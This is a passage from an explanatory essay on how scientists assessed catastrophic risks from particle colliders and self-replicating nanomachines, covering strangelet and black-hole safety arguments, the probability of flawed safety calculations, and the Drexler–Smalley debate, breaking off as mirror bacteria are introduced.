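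But the products of cosmic-ray collisions usually move much faster than those of collider collisions can. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so their momenta cancel and anything they create may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary nucleus, and the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break apart before it slowed down enough to start absorbing nuclei, and a fast black hole with no electric charge could pass straight through the Earth. The Earth's survival therefore does not show that slow strangelets or black holes would be harmless. This problem does not affect the argument about vacuum decay, since a decay would spread regardless of how fast the particles that started it were moving.

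### Repairing the argument for RHIC

Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that would make slow strangelets and found them in space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet almost head-on. A strangelet made there would come to rest in the gas between the stars, and some of that gas would later form a new star. The strangelet would then consume the star, releasing roughly a hundred times the energy that a supernova releases as light and motion.

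Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so strangelets cannot be destroying many stars. Dar and colleagues calculated from this that a single RHIC collision had less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a slow strangelet. Even if the chance were that high, RHIC would have to run for about 500 million years on average to produce one. A star that burned too slowly to look like a supernova would still brighten its galaxy, which gave a similar limit.

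Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon instead. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly. Its soil also contains iron, a much closer match for gold than the light gases in the Earth's air. They assumed a small fraction of any strangelets produced there would be slow enough to survive. On that assumption, they used the Moon's continued existence to set an upper limit on the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime, but the limit depended on which natural collisions they counted as equivalent to RHIC's.

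| Collisions on the Moon | Upper limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold or similar on iron, at the same lower energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |

The lunar limit disappears for the collisions that most resemble RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the strongest version of the limit because theory and earlier experiments suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron was heavy enough to make them. The lunar evidence therefore also depends on theory, and Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, objected that Jaffe and colleagues had not shown their assumptions to be nearly certain.

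The supernova argument also had a gap. A strangelet might last long enough to start growing in the walls of a collider but decay long before the surrounding gas formed a star. It would have had as much time to grow on the Moon as at RHIC, so the lunar argument covers this case, but only if some lunar strangelets were slow. If strangelets were short-lived and no lunar ones were slow, neither argument would apply. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit.

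They relied mainly on the physics of making strangelets. A strangelet is cold and delicate, and a collision of gold nuclei is extremely hot, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using the rates at which earlier experiments had produced ordinary light nuclei, they estimated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions, even if strangelets could exist. They also pointed out that finding a gap in the evidence from the Moon or supernovae did not make strangelets easier to produce.

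### Four protections against a black hole at the LHC

According to general relativity, the LHC could not make black holes. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories were right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines several reasons why these would be harmless, each time considering what would happen if the previous reason were wrong.

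The most basic reason is that a microscopic black hole should disappear almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes lose energy as radiation, and one small enough for the LHC to make should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. No experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly, so Giddings and Mangano added a more general argument. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless some conserved quantity prevents it. A black hole made from ordinary particles would have only conserved quantities that ordinary particles can carry, so it should be able to decay back into them.

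If black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged particles. Cosmic rays would have made the same black holes. Physicists understand how matter slows fast charged objects, so they can infer that the lighter ones would have stopped inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. Both have survived for billions of years. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be stable and also lose its charge. The process that would remove the charge relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one occurred without the other.

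They nevertheless assumed that a stable, neutral black hole had become trapped inside the Earth, and calculated how quickly it could grow. At first it would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and could capture one only when its gravity overcame the electrical forces holding the nucleus in place. Its growth would depend on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary, very weak strength. If this radius was less than about 200 ångströms, or 20 billionths of a metre, the black hole could not grow significantly before the Sun died.

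For larger crossover radii, the Earth might not last that long, so Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with roughly the mass of the Sun in a body about the size of the Earth. A sufficiently massive white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star far more quickly than it could consume the Earth. Astronomers have observed white dwarfs more than a billion years old, and their survival rules out stable black holes of this kind for any crossover radius above about 15 ångströms. Below 200 ångströms, growth inside the Earth is too slow to matter, so the two limits together leave no dangerous value.

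As in LA-602, the calculation used pessimistic assumptions in place of unknown quantities. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. The times below apply when the stronger gravity reaches as far as each version of the theory allows.

| Dimensions, including time | Shortest time to threaten the Earth | Longest time to destroy a dense star |
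|---|---|---|
| 5 | Short | A few thousand years, for a white dwarf |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Comparable to the case of 5 dimensions |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years, for a white dwarf |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years, for a neutron star |

Neutron stars are much denser than white dwarfs, and a black hole would consume them more quickly. But they are less reliable evidence, because their magnetic fields drain energy from charged cosmic rays before the rays reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays striking the companion could make neutral black holes that flew into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. Even if only a tenth of the relevant cosmic rays were protons, a typical pair would have supplied about ten of the heaviest black holes in a billion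 years.

The remaining doubt was whether enough cosmic rays at the highest energies were protons, since heavier nuclei would produce fewer black holes. Neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not affect, could also have made black holes in neutron stars. But nobody had measured how many neutrinos arrived at the necessary energies, and in some theories they interact too weakly to make black holes. Giddings and Mangano therefore used neutron stars only as additional support.

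### Plaga's objection and the reply

The white dwarf argument assumes that a black hole able to harm the Earth would also destroy a star. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (Plaga, 2008) describes a black hole for which this might not be true. The paper uses a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a black hole emits very weak Hawking radiation while it is small and stronger radiation as it gains mass.

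In Plaga's example, the black hole grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. Its radiation then pushes back the surrounding matter enough to stop its growth, and it converts whatever it still absorbs into energy. He calculated that it would release about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, comparable to a major thermonuclear explosion every second. This would be catastrophic on Earth, but in a white dwarf the same black hole would release only about one ten-thousandth of the energy the star already loses as it cools, so astronomers would not notice it.

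Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had overestimated the radiated power by a factor of 10²³. A black hole radiates less as its radius increases, and by the usual formula one as large as Plaga's would emit only about a tenth of a microwatt. He had calculated the power from its mass, using a relation that holds for ordinary black holes, but an ordinary black hole of that mass would be vastly smaller and therefore much brighter. His model was supposed to weaken the radiation, but this mistake made it far stronger. Giddings and Mangano also argued that, even without the mistake, the radiation would not slow the black hole's growth in a white dwarf enough to save the star.

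In a later version of his paper, Plaga answered that they had judged his model by the formula it was meant to replace. He said he had used the ordinary relation only to set the overall level of the radiation at a reference mass. But the enormous power comes from that level, so his answer does not seem to remove the inconsistency. In 2009, Casadio, Harms and a colleague also used the model to argue against catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that they had excluded the dangerous range of one of its parameters without giving a reason.

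Plaga also raised an objection that the reply did not address. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes heavy enough for existing theory to describe, but the lightest ones might interact more weakly than expected and pass through white dwarfs without stopping. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the controversy, notes that the reply left some of Plaga's arguments unanswered. This objection is harder to settle by calculation because nobody can reliably predict how the lightest black holes would behave.

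He suggested raising the collision energy in steps rather than imposing a permanent ban. Each step would increase the energy by about a factor of two, after a check for signs of danger. Operators would also watch for long-lived black holes so that they could stop the machine if one appeared.

### What operation has added

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000, and its results tested some of the assumptions behind the earlier safety arguments. In 2008, Ellis and colleagues reported that collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, and collisions between gold nuclei both produced particles in the proportions that the furnace model predicted. The particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed for strangelets on the Moon. Experiments also found no strangelets and no sign of a proposed process in which the hot material would become richer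 in strange quarks as it cooled. These results strengthened the case for using iron collisions on the Moon as evidence about gold collisions at RHIC.

Data from RHIC also supported the prediction that strangelets would be harder to make at higher energies. Strangelets would need a high density of protons and neutrons to form, and this density was lower in RHIC's collisions than in those at lower-energy machines. Ellis and colleagues expected it to be even lower at the LHC.

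The LHC's energy rose in stages for engineering reasons. It began high-energy proton collisions in 2010 at half its design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts, then reached 13 trillion in 2015 and 13.6 trillion in 2022. Its experiments have searched for microscopic black holes and found none, which counts against the theories in which the LHC could make them. The Earth's survival over the same years is much weaker evidence about black holes that would take thousands of years to grow. The best evidence about those is still the age of white dwarfs.

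## How far a safety calculation can be trusted

Dar and colleagues' limit on strangelet production implied that ten years of collisions at RHIC had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. That figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and even careful physicists make mistakes.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord and colleagues express this problem in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe could happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

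P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

If P(X|A) stands for the probability of X given A, then P(X and A) equals P(X|A) multiplied by P(A). The same step for the other case gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, but thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The reader's overall estimate is then about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the report's figure.

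| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a new calculation that lowered the reported figure to one in a trillion, or even to zero, would still leave the total at about one in a million.

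Research on biomedical papers suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of these papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious errors is probably higher, since many never lead to a retraction, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

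The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking a machine safe, but it does not make the machine dangerous, and there may be other reasons to think it safe. Ord and colleagues still thought that the LHC's safety case left too much uncertainty. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was. But someone who already considered the theories of extra dimensions needed for a disaster far-fetched could reasonably put that chance much lower.

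### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into a general theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

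The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 is the most relevant example, because the laboratory that designed the bomb, Los Alamos, had also produced the report on atmospheric ignition. Its physicists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, and those reactions contributed much of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

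Longer arguments have more opportunities for error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument about strangelets. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the limit the argument was supposed to establish.

A second argument helps if it can hold even when the first is flawed. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This is why Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for backing each argument about black holes with another. But arguments about the same machine are rarely fully independent. If a flaw in one made a flaw in the other 10% likely, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000.

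### Survivors as witnesses

One of the cosmic-ray arguments was flawed. Hut and Rees had relied on the absence of vacuum decay so far, but nobody could have survived it to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom described this as a selection effect in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), which appeared when RHIC had been running for five years. Observers can only exist in places that have not been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years, people in an exceptionally lucky region would see a long history without disaster.

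For strangelets and black holes, some evidence does not depend on Earth's survival. People would probably still be here if Neptune had collapsed, so its survival for 4.6 billion years is some evidence against these hazards. The survival of old stars is evidence for the same reason. Vacuum decay is harder to assess this way because it would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it before it reached them.

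Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate the natural risk of catastrophes that destroy whole regions of space. If these catastrophes strike at random and regions survive for an average time τ, the probability that a region lasts for a time t is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long enough to produce late planets, so most observers should live on early ones. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ was more than 1.1 billion years, which put the natural risk at no more than about one in a billion a year. They also assumed, from Jaffe and colleagues' report, that nature would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, which gave a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

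The physicist Adrian Kent, who had already criticised the RHIC report, rejected the inference in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. He pointed out that a strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If such disasters happen at a constant rate, a planet that formed early and one that formed late have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years. The Earth's late formation is therefore no evidence about the rate, unless the catastrophe would also have prevented the planet from forming.

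Vacuum decay would have done so. In the extended version of their paper, dated December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier version. They now use the formation date chiefly for vacuum decay and rely on planets and stars for strangelets and black holes, which largely answers his main objection. But Kent had another objection, that Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only 10 between natural and accelerator risks. Tegmark and Bostrom still use 1,000, which they simply assume is correct. With a factor of 10, their limit would be 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

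### How small is small enough?

Tegmark and Bostrom called a risk of 10⁻¹² a year "reassuringly small". Kent disagreed because of the number of lives at stake. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the upper limits on the risk from RHIC by a world population of 6 billion. Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 in 100 million allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and Jaffe and colleagues' weakest limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000.

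These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. But anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk equals it. Kent doubted that the American government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists who had calculated the limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Yet this is a standard way to compare risks of different sizes, and Kent argued that it favoured the experiment, since most people would pay extra to avoid a large disaster.

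Kent also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed group of people below one in a million a year. The accidents it covered would typically kill fewer than ten people. If one killed five, the policy would allow an average of five millionths of a death a year. Human extinction would kill 6 billion people, so the same allowance would limit its risk to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Dar and colleagues' limit, averaged over ten years, was about two million times higher. If people in the next billion years count equally, his rough estimate of the acceptable risk falls to 10⁻²² a year.

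Some people involved in collider policy had suggested a looser standard, which would allow an experiment if it was less likely than an asteroid to end human life. Kent put the asteroid risk at roughly one in a billion a year. He replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, just as a factory could not excuse killing people by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

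Jaffe and colleagues' first draft described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation on the basis of the revised report.

### Changing reasons, and the courts

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how CERN's safety case for the LHC also changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might, if space had extra dimensions. In 2003, a CERN study concluded that any such black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation. In 2004, William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned whether that radiation had been securely established. CERN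 commissioned more work, which led to the argument from white dwarfs in 2008.

Johnson's claim that CERN stopped relying on evaporation is too strong, since Giddings and Mangano still began with it, and Unruh himself thought physics would have to be very strange for black holes not to evaporate. But new theoretical work had challenged two confident assurances within about two years of each, which suggests that the chance of a flaw was not tiny. CERN concluded throughout that the LHC was safe. Critics could take this consistency as a sign that CERN had decided in advance, and John Ellis, a physicist who worked on the 2008 report, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". The same consistency would also be expected if the LHC was safe for several different reasons.

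Johnson's earlier study, *The Black Hole Case*, describes how the claims became stronger as the 2008 findings moved through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk. CERN's safety group, whose five members all came from the laboratory's theory division, wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's policy committee then said the work excluded any possibility of danger.

Opponents of the LHC went to court in several places, but by the end of 2009 no court had ruled on whether it was safe. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government to obtain an environmental impact statement, but in 2008 the judge ruled that the government's part in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction. A Swiss court dismissed another case because a treaty gave CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a short e-mail without reasons.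 A German case was still before the country's constitutional court in early 2009.

American courts can grant a temporary injunction when a case raises serious questions and the plaintiff would suffer far more without the injunction than the defendant would with it. The destruction of the Earth easily outweighs a delayed experiment at CERN, so the ruling would depend on whether the question is serious. That would be hard for a judge to decide, because the judge might have only days and would need help from physicists whose careers were tied to CERN or critics who feared for their lives.

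Cost-benefit analysis did not provide a reliable answer either. The American judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed a one in 10 million annual chance of disaster, and calculated that RHIC would produce a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed Posner's figures for the research benefits and the value of a life, which were largely guesses, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

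Johnson suggested that judges examine how likely the scientists were to be wrong. Judges could ask how new the theory was, how actively physicists disputed it, and whether the people assessing the risk had a stake in the result. The answers would help a judge estimate the chance that the safety calculation was flawed, but would be much less useful for estimating the chance of disaster if it was.

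### Would this forbid too much?

Applying both Kent's limit and the formula seems to rule out almost every experiment that could conceivably cause extinction. Suppose a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. To keep the risk below 10⁻¹⁵, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹². Nobody could defend such a precise judgement about what would happen if their own reasoning were wrong.

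The formula alone is not so restrictive. It applies best to long, untested arguments about enormous harms, and even there it leaves open how much risk to accept. It does not apply to dropping a pencil, where the imagined disasters on each side cancel out, and it does not make every small probability suspect, since people can calculate lottery odds very accurately. Most of the severity comes from Kent's limit on acceptable risk. He allowed that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit, and that a policy would need revising if nobody could apply it consistently. He thought that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have considerably lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk.

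Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong to raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the 10% chance that they were right would still raise it to about one in 10 million.

The same reasoning weakens very confident predictions of doom. Suppose someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares argues that superhuman AI has a 99.9% chance of killing everyone, and a reader would put the chance at 5% without that argument. If the reader thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, they should put the overall risk at about 81%. Even if they think a flaw is 90% likely, they should still put the risk at about 14%.

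## Design studies of things nobody can build: nanotechnology and mirror bacteria

The physicists who assessed colliders knew which machine they were assessing. When nobody can build a technology, people have only a design to study, and they must ask whether it would work as well as what it would do. In the 1980s, this kind of reasoning led to the fear that self-copying machines would consume all living things, which most chemists came to dismiss. In 2024, it led to a warning about mirror bacteria, partly from scientists who had hoped to make them.

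### Thirty-six doublings

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular assemblers, machines smaller than a cell that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. With the right instructions, an assembler could also build a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his estimate of how long this would take. He added up the atoms in the arms, the tape reader, a simple computer and the other parts, and got fewer than 150 million, but assumed a billion to be safe.

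Drexler based the machine's working speed on that of enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would need 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to copy a structure of a billion atoms. A bacterium takes about as long to divide in good conditions.

One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies would make copies too, so the number N of machines after t seconds would be

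N = 2^(t/1,000)

Ten hours (36,000 seconds) allows 36 doublings, which gives about 69 billion machines. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and, at the same rate, outweigh the Earth within two days, although they would run out of raw material long before that.

This undisputed arithmetic applies equally to bacteria, which have not outweighed the Earth because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler's warning therefore depended on his claim that replicators could be tougher than bacteria and able to consume a wider range of food. In that case, he wrote, they might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

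### Waste heat as a limit

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first quantitative study of the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He used the word "ecophagy" for machines consuming the biosphere. He estimated that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23% is carbon, the main material in most designs for such machines.

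He began with the worst case. The simplest machine that could digest living matter of every kind would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, the descendants of one machine would use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

Distance would slow the machines after an accidental release. If the wind carried them at 10 metres a second from a single laboratory, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. Someone who deliberately released them at a million evenly spaced sites could reduce this to 40 minutes. Shortages of some elements could also slow them. Living things contain so little sulphur that machines built to the existing designs might take up to 41 times longer to copy themselves, but a designer could probably find a way to use less.

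Freitas thought waste heat was a more serious obstacle. Building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 million joules, so converting the whole biosphere would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more. If its surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more. At that rate, losing the heat would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months.

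Machines that worked faster would make the planet hotter and so be easier to notice. They could not speed up indefinitely, because their food would eventually boil or burn. Even if they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, their last doubling would take about 12 days. The heat from slower machines might go unnoticed, but they would need many years, and people could look for them directly by sampling land and sea. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring of heat and samples would probably give people time to respond to every form of ecophagy he had examined.

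The 20-month estimate depends on how efficiently the machines use energy. Drexler had suggested that a very efficient process might release a thousandth as much heat, and by Freitas's figures such machines could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas replied that no known design could be that efficient. He may well have been right, but his argument is weaker than the one in LA-602, which used a deliberately pessimistic fusion rate. Freitas used the efficiency he considered likely, so a more efficient design would undermine his conclusion.

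In an online response, Peter McCluskey pointed out that machines do not have to convert living things into copies of themselves to kill them. He thought the limit should be based on the minimum energy needed to disable the biosphere, which might allow destruction to spread about ten times faster. He also doubted that detection was the hardest part, since people can see a wildfire and still fail to stop it.

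One of Freitas's own scenarios illustrates McCluskey's second point. Airborne machines that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide could block 1% of the sunlight after about 1.85 days, when existing instruments would detect them, and nearly all of it 3.5 hours later. Freitas proposed to remove them with a fleet of defensive nanorobots carrying nets, which would need about a day to sweep the atmosphere. He argued that the defenders could catch up because the machines would multiply more slowly once they shaded one another. But the defensive fleet was also hypothetical, and somebody would have to build it in advance.

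Freitas thought grey goo was unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that could eat anything would take long and deliberate work to design. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves. He exempted computer simulations, as well as living organisms, for which American guidelines on recombinant DNA already existed. He also wanted satellite monitoring for unexplained hot spots and a research programme on defences.

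### Joy's call for relinquishment

Freitas was responding partly to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them without rare materials or large factories. He called for relinquishment, meaning that people should give up the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

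Clarke was objecting to calls of this kind when he argued that a ban might itself cause a catastrophe. Supporters of nanotechnology made a more specific objection. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an attempt to block the research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defences. A broad ban could do harm in this way, but the objection applies much less to Freitas's moratorium, which would have let research on defences continue. Joy put little trust in defences anyway. He worried that a shield of defensive machines might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect.

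John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, thought Joy had left out society. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) compares his essay to earlier forecasts that treated technology as if nothing else affected it. In 1940, a physicist predicted that uranium would soon power homes and cars. In 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but about 100 were operating when Brown and Duguid wrote.

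Their main example of a social brake was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and customers in several countries turned against it. The company Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, but faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when StarLink turned up in other crops.

The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust Joy's confidence about where technology was going, but they offer little reassurance, since a forecaster can be wrong in either direction. Brown and Duguid quote a supporter of genetically modified food who declared the industry dead, yet farmers now plant modified crops on about 200 million hectares a year. Customers and courts also slowed modified food over several years, and they were acting on products that companies wanted to sell. Such pressure would do little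 about a replicator that escaped from a laboratory even once. Brown and Duguid recognised that self-replication was a special problem, and suggested looking for limits in the material surroundings a replicator would need, as Freitas had done.

### Smalley's objections and Drexler's answers

All of this assumed that someone could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought it was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need several tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded.

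*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this. Drexler began by denying that he had ever proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules in position and let them react, and each molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without any fingers.

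Smalley accepted the comparison but argued that it limited what an assembler could make. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone, but they cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that was as precise as an enzyme's but did not need water, Smalley wanted to know what it was.

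Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and holding each molecule in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. He referred Smalley to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the calculations. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but rarely the one you want. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably this way.

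By the end, the disagreement had narrowed to how many chemical reactions a machine can control by position alone, and how often it would make mistakes. Only experiments could answer that, and neither man had the results. Smalley overreached in claiming that Drexler's failure to describe a working strategy amounted to admitting that the idea could not work. Drexler's supporters also claimed too much. The New Atlantis (2004) maintained that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. Surviving criticism for ten years is some evidence that a design breaks no known law of physics, but it does not show that anyone could build it.

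The politics of the debate made it harder for outsiders to judge. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology, and he feared that talk of disaster would frighten the public. Drexler accused him of calming people with false claims that molecular manufacturing was impossible. But neither man's position supported restricting it. Smalley saw nothing to restrict, while Drexler thought the danger of abuse made it essential for the United States and its allies to develop the technology first, and that restricting it would be like disarming alone.

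### From replicators to particles

In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on new technologies, made the best-known call for a moratorium. It warned about self-replicating machines, but what it asked governments to halt was the commercial production of new nanomaterials, which were already on sale in products such as sunscreen. Their particles are so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and toxicologists had hardly tested them.

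That year, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible, and no serious interest in developing them. The academies rejected a general moratorium but recommended that regulators treat substances in the form of nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that people avoid releasing nanoparticles into the environment until more was known. This was ordinary precaution, since toxicologists could test nanoparticles on animals.

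In the same year, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A factory could stay in one place, take its instructions from outside and run on specially prepared chemicals. It could even make the parts of another factory, but nothing in it could move around and feed itself, any more than a machine tool can. They thought this would also be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of independent machines. In a newspaper article that June, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from serious issues such as competition between countries.

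Phoenix and Drexler still thought that physical law allowed runaway replicators, although nobody could build one with the tools of the time. But they showed that the industry would not need replicators. Grey goo had seemed likely to arise by accident because the industry was expected to use them. Without that need, someone would have to make grey goo on purpose, and a ban on free-living replicators would hinder the industry very little.

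Two years later, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's proposals at the request of Congress. It concluded, more fairly than either side had in 2003, that nobody could reliably predict such systems' range of reactions, speed or error rate, and it recommended experiments to find out.

Progress since then has been slow. In 1989, IBM researchers had already used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 individual xenon atoms into the company's name. In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in order, but it works in a liquid and is much slower than a ribosome. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler of the kind Drexler described. The slow progress fits Smalley's view but does not prove it, because few people have tried to build an assembler.

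### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. This property is called chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so such an organism could come only from a laboratory.

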